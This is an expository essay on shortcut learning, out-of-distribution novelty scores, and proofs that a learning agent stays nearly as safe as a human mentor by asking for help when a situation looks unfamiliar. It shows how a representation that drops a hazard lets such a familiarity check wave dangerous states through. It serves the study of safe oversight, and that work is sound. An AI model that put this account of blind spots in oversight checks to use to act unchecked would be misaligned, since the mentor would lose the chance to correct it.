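# Shortcut learning and inputs that look familiar but carry an unfamiliar hazard

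## Shortcuts, novelty scores and catastrophe risk

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network solves its training task with a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. A common example is a classifier that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Most of the water birds in its training pictures have water behind them, so the network can do well by using the background alone. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the danger with a hypothetical boat on water. The boat belongs to neither class, so a reliable detector would flag it as unknown. A classifier that relies on the background can label it a water bird with high confidence, and the boat then passes as familiar. When they tested such a classifier on ordinary water scenes that had not been altered to fool it, it labelled 93.9% of them water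 birds on average.

Shortcut learning is a nuisance in a bird classifier, but it becomes a safety problem when a machine acts because a situation looks familiar. In some designs for safe learning agents, the agent acts alone when a situation resembles one that a supervisor, called the mentor, has already taught it to handle. Otherwise it asks the mentor, which takes the mentor's time. The guarantees for these designs assume that similar situations carry similar danger, which theorists call local generalization. But a network can measure similarity only by the features it has learned, so if it has learned to detect water, it will rate a boat on a lake as similar to a duck on a lake.

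### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world ones. Its toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right.

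Many rules fit those pictures. An overfitting rule gives the right answer on the training pictures but fails on new ones from the same source. At least three other rules also work on the new pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Only shape, the intended rule, still works when the objects move or change size. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the category.

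Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location, so they didn't indicate which rule the network's makers wanted. The network learned location partly because of its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, the usual design for images, could not have learned this shortcut. More data often doesn't fix the problem, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. Cows do mostly stand on grass, so a billion pictures would show the same pattern as a thousand.

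Such a rule relies on a shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature. Researchers usually test a network on pictures held back at random from the same collection, and a shortcut passes that test by definition. To expose it, they need out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Ming and colleagues divide OOD inputs of unknown classes by whether the misleading feature is present. A spurious OOD input contains that feature but lacks anything that defines a known class, as with the boat on water. A cat indoors has neither the background nor the bird. Most standard benchmarks for OOD detection consist of inputs like the cat, so a good result on them is little evidence that a method can detect inputs like the boat.

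### From picture to novelty score

A network processes an input in stages. The list of numbers in its last layer before the output is the input's representation, or embedding, written *h(x)* below. In the image network that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, this list has 512 entries. A final layer turns *h(x)* into one number per known class, the logits *zⱼ*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

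pⱼ(x) = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

A novelty score reduces all this to one number that measures how much an input differs from the training data. Below, a higher score always means a more novel input, though several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

The oldest of the four scores here comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, who used the highest softmax probability:

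novelty = 1 − maxⱼ pⱼ(x)

An input counts as novel when no known class receives most of the probability. The top probability itself is a poor guide to confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise an average top probability of 91%. Ranking inputs by their top probability is more useful, because familiar and correctly classified inputs tend to score even higher.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the top probability with the energy, here in its simplest form:

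E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Under the energy score, an input counts as novel when the combined evidence for all known classes is weak. This score differs from the top softmax probability because softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a large top logit, so adding the two terms cancels some of the signal. In one of their examples, a familiar picture and an OOD picture had nearly indistinguishable top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

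Energy remains a standard novelty score, but some classes receive larger logits regardless of the evidence in the picture. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

The other two scores work on the representation directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average representation μⱼ of each class and a single covariance matrix *S*, which records how widely the training representations spread around those averages in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

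M(x) = minⱼ (h(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μⱼ)

An input counts as novel when it lies far from every class centre, with distance in each direction measured relative to the spread of the training data in that direction. A small deviation in a direction where the training data hardly vary can therefore add more to the novelty score than a large deviation where they vary widely.

This treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the representations of a trained network and found that the clouds did not have that shape. Their own score makes no such assumption. It scales every representation to length one, *u(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖*, and measures the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example:

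R(x) = ‖u(x) − u₍ₖ₎‖

An input counts as novel when its *k*-th closest training example is far away, with *k* set to 50 for one common dataset. Of the four, this method comes closest to the wording of a familiarity check. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same method and sets the cutoff so that only a small, chosen share of the reference examples exceed it.

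All four scores depend on the input only through *h(x)*, since the logits are a function of *h(x)*. Two inputs with the same representation therefore get the same score, however different they look to a person. If a network's representation encodes the water but not the bird, none of these scores can distinguish a boat on the water from the bird.

### Grading a detector

Using a novelty score as a check requires a threshold. Researchers usually set it using only familiar inputs, so that the detector accepts 95% of them. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the same threshold accepts as familiar, so lower is better. (FPR stands for false positive rate, where "positive" means familiar by convention.) AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random OOD input receives a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

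Suppose twenty familiar pictures have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on to 20, and four OOD pictures have scores of 5.5, 15.5, 25 and 30. A threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of the familiar pictures (95%) and two of the four OOD pictures, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC compares every OOD picture with every familiar one, which gives 80 pairs. The OOD picture at 5.5 scores higher than 5 familiar pictures, the one at 15.5 scores higher than 15, and the other two score higher than all 20. The OOD picture therefore has the higher score in 60 of the 80 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

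Sun and colleagues compared the four scores on a single network they had trained on small photographs in ten classes. Their 2022 figures are averages over five OOD datasets.

| Novelty score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 57.7% | 0.909 |
| Energy | 38.0% | 0.931 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 0.865 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 29.2% | 0.946 |

The softmax score accepted more than half of the OOD pictures despite an AUROC above 0.9. Later models still have this problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores that use the logits.

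Averages can also hide a detector's failure on a subset of inputs. A detector might rank 90 of 100 OOD inputs above every familiar input, while the other 10 have the same spread of scores as familiar inputs. Its AUROC would be 0.95 and its FPR95 would be 9.5%, both respectable, even though it is useless on those 10. Neither figure would show whether those 10 were the dangerous ones.

Li and colleagues produced a blind spot of this kind in a small experiment. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network didn't need the features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and its representations of the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

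### New, wrong and dangerous

Research on OOD detection often treats three questions as one: whether an input comes from a new source, whether the model will make an error on it, and how much harm an error would cause.

It can be unclear even whether an input comes from the original source. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test pictures step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the pictures stopped belonging to the original source. An unknown class is a clearer case, but the scores don't directly measure whether a class is unknown. Li and colleagues argue that a score built on representations measures whether an input's features are unusual, while a score built on logits measures whether the model is unsure which known label to assign. A picture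 of a boat on water can therefore belong to an unknown class even if its features are familiar and the model confidently assigns it a known label.

To separate novelty from error, Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. Scope belongs to a particular model, and a second network trained on the same data would have a different one. A model's scope can also differ from its training distribution. The model may correctly label a brightened truck that is new to it, in which case a perfect OOD detector would reject the image unnecessarily. The same detector would accept a picture much like the training pictures even if the model mislabels it. Guérin and colleagues warn that accepting such errors can be catastrophic in a safety-critical system, and that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

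Catastrophe risk is the probability that an action in a given situation causes irreparable harm, so the risk from a wrong label depends on what somebody does with it. If a photo archive files a boat under water birds, an editor corrects the entry. But if a ship's autopilot holds its course for water birds, because birds fly off, and calls the helmsman only for unfamiliar objects, the same picture with the same wrong label and low novelty score leads to a collision. Risk can also change without any error, as when a runway detector correctly outlines a runway while another aircraft is standing on it.

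Engineers who build monitors for such systems have begun to treat these matters separately. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitors for operating conditions outside the design limits, for inputs unlike the training data, and for anomalous behaviour of the model itself. They note that many threatening inputs cause no failure, and that leaving the design limits is not necessarily a safety problem. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue for judging the competence of the whole robot under new conditions rather than the learned model in isolation.

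*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes a detector that responds to how poorly a robot performs its task in a new environment, so only changes relevant to the task can trigger it. This suits a robot that can recover from a few bad trials. When the harm is irreparable, the detector responds too late, and the agent has to rely on a score it can compute before it acts.

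With the autopilot as the agent and the helmsman as its mentor, the possible outcomes are these:

| | Catastrophe risk unchanged | Catastrophe risk changed for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | A duck on another lake: the autopilot holds its course safely | A small boat on open water: the autopilot holds its course and hits it |
| Looks unfamiliar | A duck in orange evening light: the autopilot calls the helmsman for nothing | A harbour wall at night: the autopilot calls the helmsman in time |

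A needless call takes a minute of the helmsman's time, but the boat is the case that breaks a safety guarantee. The check raises no alarm, so the helmsman never gets the chance to correct the autopilot.

A stricter threshold helps only to the extent that boats tend to score higher than ducks. If both have the same distribution of scores, an autopilot that calls the helmsman for 95% of boats will also do so for 95% of ducks, which saves the helmsman little work. The solution is a representation that retains the hazard-relevant feature, meaning the property of the situation that the risk depends on.

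Even then, the distance has to give that feature enough weight. Li and colleagues kept only the directions of the representation that best separated familiar inputs from a given OOD dataset, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, they needed the OOD data to find those directions, and directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

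## Theory: what a familiarity check must measure for a safety guarantee to hold

How much weight a distance must give the hazard depends on the safety guarantee that relies on it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent much like the autopilot with its helmsman becomes, given enough time, almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Both proofs rely on local generalization and on correct distances between situations.

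### Learning without trial and error

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every action and make up early losses later. This doesn't work if one wrong action causes a loss the agent can never make up. Plaut and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent can't tell them apart without trying one, and it gets only one try. A mentor avoids the problem by showing the agent which action to take.

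In the 2024 model, the agent sees a state *s* at each step and takes an action *a*. The payoff, written safe(s, a) here, is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened earlier. It equals one minus the catastrophe risk. The agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product of its payoffs:

safe(s₁, a₁) × safe(s₂, a₂) × … × safe(s_T, a_T)

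Small risks compound quickly over many steps. If the chance of getting through each step is 99.9%, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 37%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 is less than 0.01%. The total risk over all steps therefore has to be small, not just the average risk per step.

Plaut and colleagues measure the agent by its regret, which is the mentor's chance of getting through all the steps minus the agent's. They want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as *T* grows. The mentor may be imperfect, and the agent then inherits the imperfection. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

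The agent never observes its payoffs. A driver who comes through a blind bend knows that there was no crash, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The agent learns only what the mentor would do in the states where it asks. Its behaviour is therefore the same whatever the payoffs are, and the proven bound covers every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions. But the agent could not tell from its experience if the real payoffs violated those assumptions.

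### Local generalization

The main assumption concerns borrowed advice. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state *s*. Local generalization holds if there is a constant *L* such that, for every pair of states *s* and *s′*,

|safe(s, m(s)) − safe(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Both terms on the left are chances of avoiding catastrophe in the same state *s*. The first is for the mentor's action in *s*, and the second is for the action the mentor chose in *s′*. If *L* is 0.5 and the two states are 0.01 apart, using the action from *s′* in *s* changes the risk by at most 0.005.

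This assumption is weaker than requiring similar states to be equally dangerous. A foggy harbour may be more dangerous than a clear one whatever anyone does, but if the helmsman would steer the same course in both, the left side is zero. The assumption constrains the distance between two states only where the mentor would act differently in them and the difference affects safety. A duck and a small boat are such a pair, because the helmsman holds course for the duck and turns for the boat. The distance between them therefore can't be small.

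Lipschitz continuity, a more familiar assumption, requires the payoff of any fixed action to change by at most *L* times the distance between two states. Plaut and colleagues show that it implies local generalization with the constant 2L if the mentor always picks the safest action. The constant doubles because the proof uses the Lipschitz bound twice. The payoff of the borrowed action, m(s′), differs between *s* and *s′* by at most L · ‖s − s′‖, and so does the payoff of m(s). Since m(s′) is at least as safe as m(s) at *s′*, its payoff at *s* can be lower than that of m(s) by at most 2L · ‖s − s′‖.

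The 2025 paper makes the same assumption about next states. Their probabilities after the mentor's action for *s* and after the borrowed action may differ by at most *L* times the distance. So two states count as close only if the borrowed action leads to similar consequences.

### When the agent asks

The algorithm in the 2025 paper combines an ordinary learning algorithm, called the default policy below, with a familiarity check. Each step goes as follows:

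1. The default policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent goes through its list of taught states, keeps those where the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the nearest.
3. If the nearest one is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor. It takes the mentor's action and adds the state and the answer to its list.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

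The second step ignores taught states whose answer differs from the proposed action. Suppose the helmsman once turned the ship for a boat in a bay, and the default policy now proposes holding course in almost the same situation. The situation is familiar, but only a nearby state where the helmsman held course would support doing so now. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues has no such restriction, since it measures the distance to training examples of any class.

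The agent also asks the mentor at random on about *k* of the *T* steps, whether or not the state is familiar. These questions train the default policy. In one version, the default policy is a weighted vote among many candidate policies, and a candidate loses weight when it disagrees with the mentor's answer. If the state is familiar, the agent still takes the proposed action, so a random question doesn't protect it on that step.

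OOD detectors are usually tested with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which controls how often the agent asks needlessly. In the proof, the threshold ε has to limit the loss from a single mistake, and it shrinks as the number of steps grows. A detector can therefore accept exactly 95% of familiar inputs with a threshold far above the value the proof requires.

### Why the bound holds

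The proof multiplies the largest possible loss from a mistake by the expected number of mistakes. A mistake here is a step where the default policy proposes a different action from the mentor's.

When the agent acts alone, the current state *s* is within ε of a taught state *s′*, and the agent takes the action the mentor took in *s′*. By local generalization, that action's payoff in *s* is at most L · ε below the payoff of the mentor's action for *s*. When the agent asks, it takes the mentor's action and loses nothing.

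To count the mistakes, suppose that some candidate policy agrees with the mentor everywhere, and that the candidates have Littlestone dimension *d*. This number measures how hard a set of policies is to learn. A learner that gets the right answer after every step can keep its mistakes to *d*, even if an adversary picks the states. The agent gets an answer at random on only *k* of the *T* steps, so it notices a fraction k/T of its mistakes. It makes at most *d* mistakes that it notices, and therefore at most d · T/k on average in total. Calling this number *R* gives the bound:

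total added risk ≤ L · ε · R

This bound applies to the sum of the losses over all steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that it also applies to the difference between the two products, because that difference can't exceed the sum of the differences at each step. The 2025 paper instead measures regret by the logarithm of the ratio of the two products, and the bound is then L · ε · R divided by the lowest possible payoff.

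The questions fall into three groups. The first is the *k* random questions. The second is the questions asked at steps where the default policy was wrong, which number at most *R* on average. The third is the questions asked when the default policy was right but had no nearby support. Any two states in this third group with the same answer must be more than ε apart, so only a limited number fit into a bounded region. If the states have *n* dimensions, that limit grows in proportion to 1/εⁿ.

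In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues balance these quantities by choosing ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both the added risk and the share of steps with a question then shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). They also show that the loss of reward, compared with a mentor who starts in the same state and runs separately, is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk. Since the reward per step is at most 1, the total loss can't exceed T anyway, so this result is informative only when the bound on added risk is below 1.

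The number of steps needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. With one dimension, halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. Applying the formula directly to the 512-entry image representation described earlier gives 2¹⁰²⁶ times as many, a number with more than 300 digits. The random questions alone would take up 98% of the first hundred million steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could improve the bounds considerably. A smaller representation would also help, but it is more likely to leave out the hazard-relevant feature.

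### When an assumption is missing

The two main assumptions are local generalization and a learnable set of candidate policies. Plaut and colleagues prove that neither is enough alone.

In the first construction, local generalization holds but the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The states are random numbers between 0 and 1, an interval divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly unsafe. Which action is safe is independent across sections, so asking the mentor in one section gives no information about the others. The unsafe action is worst in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

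With 100 million steps, 10,000 questions, a million sections and *L* = 1, each wrong guess adds at most one chance in two million of catastrophe. But the agent guesses wrong on about half the steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is below one in 100,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. As *T* grows, the worst-case regret of any algorithm that asks questions on a vanishing share of steps approaches 1, even if the algorithm knows *L* and all the states in advance.

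The second construction has a very simple mentor but no local generalization. The mentor takes one action inside a single hidden section and the other action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice always causes catastrophe. With the same numbers, 10,000 questions have about a 1% chance of finding the hidden section, and about 100 of the steps fall inside it, where a single wrong action is enough for catastrophe. Asking in the neighbouring section doesn't help, because being close to a safe state is no evidence of safety. The worst-case regret again approaches 1.

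A network that relies on a shortcut can put an agent in a similar position. The hazard is rare and calls for a different action, but the network groups it with harmless states. Both theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out a general guarantee based on a simple policy class alone, though they don't imply that every such agent will fail.

### Does it suffice that a suitable embedding exists?

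A state in this theory is a list of numbers that encodes the agent's situation in any way. Plaut and colleagues argue that this makes local generalization easier to accept. The algorithm uses the encoding only to find the distance to the nearest taught state, so they conclude that an encoding that allows local generalization must exist, but the agent needn't know which one it is. They add that an OOD detector's score could serve as the distance.

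But a suitable embedding always exists, by a short argument that appears in neither paper. Suppose the available actions are numbered, and each state is represented by the number of the mentor's action there. Two states with the same mentor action are at distance 0, and using advice from one in the other changes nothing. Two states with different mentor actions are at least 1 apart, and the payoffs can't differ by more than 1, so local generalization holds with L = 1 in every problem, including the one with the hidden section. An agent with access to these distances would ask the mentor as soon as it entered the hidden section. But to compute them, it would need to know what the mentor would do, which is the information it asks the mentor for.

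Assuming that an embedding exists therefore adds no restriction, and the guarantee depends entirely on the distances. The 2025 paper makes this more explicit by assuming a nearest-neighbour distance oracle, a procedure that returns the correct distance from the current state to the nearest relevant taught state. Plaut and colleagues argue that such a procedure is easier to obtain than a full description of the embedding. They also list this assumption as a limitation, comparing the oracle to a perfect OOD detector, which remains a major open problem.

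Their example is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar cancer risks if they are alike in density, location and so on. But if the risk jumps above 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as a single number may violate local generalization. A more nuanced encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor leaves spots of up to 3 mm alone and removes larger ones, and that leaving a larger one alone adds 0.05 to the catastrophe risk. *L* must then be at least 0.5 per millimetre for spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, at least 5 for 3 mm and 3.01 mm, and at least 50 for 3 mm and 3.001 mm. No finite *L* covers all cases. If the encoding has a second entry that is 0 up to 3 mm and 1 above it, spots on opposite sides of the limit are at least 1 apart, and *L* = 0.05 is enough. The agent benefits only if its own distance includes that second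 entry. An agent that measures distance only in millimetres will treat a 3.001 mm spot as familiar. Even a perfect OOD detector could accept that spot, since the picture may come from the same hospital archive as the training data.

### A hazard that the representation omits

A toy example, not taken from either paper, illustrates the failure. Each state is a pair (b, 0) or (b, 1), where *b* describes the background and the second entry is 1 if a hazard is present. The agent can proceed or stop. Stopping is always safe. Proceeding is always safe if there is no hazard, and safe with probability 0.5 if there is one. The mentor therefore proceeds at (b, 0) and stops at (b, 1). The network's representation keeps *b* and drops the second entry.

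Measured on the full pair, the states (b, 0) and (b, 1) are 1 apart, and local generalization holds with L = 0.5. Measured on the representation, they are at distance 0. Borrowing the advice from (b, 0) at (b, 1) lowers the payoff from 1 to 0.5, so the assumption would require

0.5 ≤ L · 0

which no finite *L* satisfies.

At the first step, the agent sees (b, 0), has no taught states and asks. The mentor proceeds, and the agent adds the answer to its list. Later the agent comes to (b, 1), and the default policy proposes to proceed. The nearest taught state with that answer is at distance 0, so the agent proceeds under any threshold. If one step in a thousand has a hazard and the default policy always proposes to proceed, the agent meets about ten hazards in 10,000 steps. Its chance of surviving ten hazards is roughly 0.1%, while the mentor would survive them all.

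The outcome depends partly on the default policy's input. If the policy receives the full state, it can learn from the random questions to stop at hazards, and the blind check matters only until it does. If it receives only *b*, the representation the check uses, it can never learn this, because no policy that depends on *b* alone matches the mentor. The proof's limits on the number of mistakes and on the harm they cause then both fail. In practice, a single network often supplies both the action and the novelty score, as in the image classifiers described earlier.

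### What an imperfect distance costs

Real distances are rarely exact and rarely blind, so the more useful case lies in between. The following derivation is also original to this discussion, but it changes only one line of the published proof. Suppose that for all pairs of states

true distance ≤ c · computed distance + δ

where the true distance is one that satisfies local generalization. The factor *c* allows for distances that are too short by some proportion. The constant δ allows for differences that the computed distance misses altogether. In the toy case δ is at least 1, and feature collapse, which the training studies below examine, makes δ large in a real network.

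The agent acts alone when the computed distance is at most ε. The true distance is then at most cε + δ, and a mistake costs at most L(cε + δ). If the number of mistakes is unchanged, the bound becomes

total added risk ≤ L · (cε + δ) · R

A designer who knows *c* can correct for it by dividing the threshold by *c*, though the agent will then ask more questions. No threshold can correct for δ, because the term L · δ · R remains even at ε = 0, where the agent acts alone only if the computed distance is exactly zero.

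For one-dimensional states with L = c = 1 and Littlestone dimension 2, the published choices are k = T^(3/4) and ε = T^(−1/2), and R = 2T/k.

| Steps *T* | Threshold ε | Mistakes *R* | Bound if δ = 0 | Bound if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 63 | 0.063 | 6.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 | 20 |

Over the range of the table, the bound falls by a factor of ten with an exact distance but rises about ninefold with δ = 0.1. The number of mistakes grows with *T* in both cases. The proof works only because the loss from each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows, and a fixed δ keeps that loss from shrinking below a certain level.

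To bring the bound down to 0.05 at 100 million steps, δ would have to be at most 0.00015. Asking more often can't remove the problem either. If the agent asks at random on a tenth of all steps, however long it runs, *R* stays at 20, but with δ = 0.1 the bound still settles at 2, and the agent never becomes self-sufficient.

A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so a proof that bounds it by 2.2 no longer offers any assurance. The agent may still cause no harm. The constant δ has to cover the worst pair of states, which the agent may seldom or never meet, or may meet at steps where the default policy happens to be right.

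If only one mistake in a thousand occurs in a state where the distance is off by 0.1, and the distances for the rest are exact, the bound at 100 million steps is about 0.04 rather than 20. But someone would have to establish that share beforehand, and we would learn little about rare hazards from a test on ordinary data. We need experiments to find out whether agents fail in this way. One of them, discussed below, uses an agent that asks for help in the video game CoinRun.

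### False familiarity and false novelty

The inequality above rules out a computed distance much shorter than the true one, but not one that is far too long. The safety half of the proof doesn't use an upper limit on the computed distance, because an agent that asks takes the mentor's action and loses nothing.

Distances that are too long instead make the agent ask more questions. If the computed distance is twice the true one, the agent treats taught states as neighbours only when they are half as far apart, so up to 2ⁿ times as many of them fit into the same n-dimensional region. The agent may then ask up to twice as many questions in one dimension and about a thousand times as many in ten.

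An agent whose check labels everything unfamiliar asks its mentor at every step, so it is exactly as safe as the mentor but saves the mentor no work. If the check labels everything familiar, the agent follows the default policy as soon as the mentor has given each answer once. Mistaking unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones therefore reduces safety, while the opposite error adds questions for the mentor. A single accuracy figure such as AUROC doesn't distinguish between these errors.

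False novelty is harmless to safety only because both papers assume the mentor's policy is fixed. The mentor therefore answers the ten-thousandth question as well as the first. But a helmsman whom the autopilot calls for every duck may start to answer without looking up, and the theory does not model this.

The asymmetry also indicates that a better distance must keep two states apart when the mentor's advice for one would be dangerous in the other. It can treat other differences in any way that stays within the budget for questions. Behavioural distances, which compare states by what actions lead to, are one attempt to meet this requirement, and they are covered in the tests of remedies below.

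### Doing without the mentor or the distance

Liaw and Plaut (2025) later removed the mentor from the model in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Their agent can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always yields a reward of 0, while following the policy yields at most 1 but can do unlimited damage. Liaw and Plaut measure unfamiliarity as distance from the origin, a fixed point where the existing policy is known to work.

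They prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always follows the policy at its first step has infinite expected regret for some combinations of inputs and rewards. They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee good performance if every input lies far from the origin, because the agent can't learn whether the policy works there without risking enormous damage.

Their agent observes the reward when it acts, so it can learn from damage that isn't fatal. But the model still requires the reward to change gradually with distance. In the toy case, a network that leaves the hazard out of its representation would place (b, 0) and (b, 1) equally far from the origin, so an agent that trusts one would trust the other.

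Another approach replaces the distance with Bayesian uncertainty. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that weighs a very broad range of possible environments and returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes optimization risky. They prove that the agent's performance approaches the best mentor's, and that its own optimizing policy won't trigger any given simple event before a mentor has. The agent is an idealization, and they leave computable approximations to future work.

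*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what happens when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. The approximation can change when the agent defers to its mentor. Training constrains the predictor only on histories and actions that occur in the training data, so its predictions elsewhere can be anything. An agent that plans with such a predictor tends to choose the actions about which the predictor is too optimistic.

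A small average error doesn't guarantee a small error in rare situations. If training reaches some history once in a thousand runs, the error there can be up to a thousand times the limit on the average error over all runs, and Suwandi proves that this increase is unavoidable in general. He derives a cautious threshold at which the approximate agent never skips a request that the ideal agent would make. He also shows by counterexample that agreement about when to defer doesn't ensure that the agent avoids the harmful event. The Bayesian approach doesn't need a distance, but it has a similar problem because the predictor may be wrong about the hazard in situations that training seldom covered.

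### Learning agents and frozen networks

The agent in these proofs never stops learning. Every question prompted by an unfamiliar state adds an entry to its list, and every random question can improve the default policy. But a deployed neural network is often frozen, so its parameters no longer change after training.

If the default policy is frozen, the limit on the number of mistakes no longer holds, even with an exact distance. A frozen policy that errs on one step in a thousand makes ten mistakes in 10,000 steps and 100,000 in 100 million. With L = 1 and the thresholds from the table, the bound rises from 0.1 to 10 between these two cases.

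The list of taught states can keep growing while the network is frozen, since adding an entry requires no training. This helps if the representation distinguishes the new state from the old ones. In the toy case it doesn't. Suppose an engineer adds the mentor's answer at (b, 1) to the list. The list then contains two answers for the same representation, "proceed" and "stop", so if the default policy proposes to proceed, there is still a supporting entry at distance 0.

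If local generalization holds, two different answers from the mentor at distance 0 would mean that both actions are equally safe there, so the algorithm has no reason to treat the conflict as a warning. An engineer who doubts the assumption could instead take the conflict as evidence that the representation has dropped something the mentor can see. That evidence appears only after someone has asked the mentor in a state that the check would have accepted. Removing the conflict then requires changing the representation, because further answers from the mentor cannot separate two states that the network encodes identically.

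## Training studies: which features a network keeps and which it drops

Whether a network encodes a boat and a duck identically depends on its training. Researchers have studied this by adding a shortcut to a dataset, training ordinary networks on it, and checking what the networks learned about the other features. In several experiments, the networks made no use of an informative feature. In others, they made little use of the feature, but a simple classifier could still recover it from their representations.

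### What the training signal contains

Most classifiers learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. Take two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the network's output, positive for one class and negative for the other. Each training example then changes a weight *w* in proportion to

y · ∂f/∂w · 1 / (1 + exp(y · f(x)))

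The last factor measures how wrong the network still is on that example. It is 0.5 when the network is undecided and approaches 0 as the network becomes confidently right.

Suppose that one input to a simple linear classifier is 1 when a hazard is present and 0 otherwise. If the hazard never occurs in training, that input's weight stays at its random starting value. If the hazard occurs but has no bearing on the right answer, a weight on it only adds noise to the output, so training pushes the weight towards zero. If the hazard does matter but the background always predicts the same answer, the weight grows at first and then stalls. With logistic loss, this happens because each update is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(y · f(x))), where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the classifier's output. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 when y · f(x) reaches 5.

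An autopilot gets no signal about boats if its training data contains none. If the data contains only distant boats, the autopilot learns to ignore boats, because the helmsman holds course for them just as he does for ducks.

The formula applies less neatly to deep networks, because no single input represents the hazard. A boat shares edges and colours with things in other pictures, so the network's representation may respond to it by accident. The formula explains why a network need not represent a hazard, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given network does.

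A network may drop a feature even when it helps to define the class. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks label an elephant. Texture is often enough to tell animals apart in ordinary photographs, so training doesn't force the network to use shape as well.

### A preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in every image. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half identified the class. They trained four common image networks on these pairs, then replaced one half of each test image with a random digit or photograph. Random digits left the networks' outputs unrelated to the class, while random photographs hardly changed the outputs. One of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy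 on the photographs alone, so the photographs weren't too difficult to classify.

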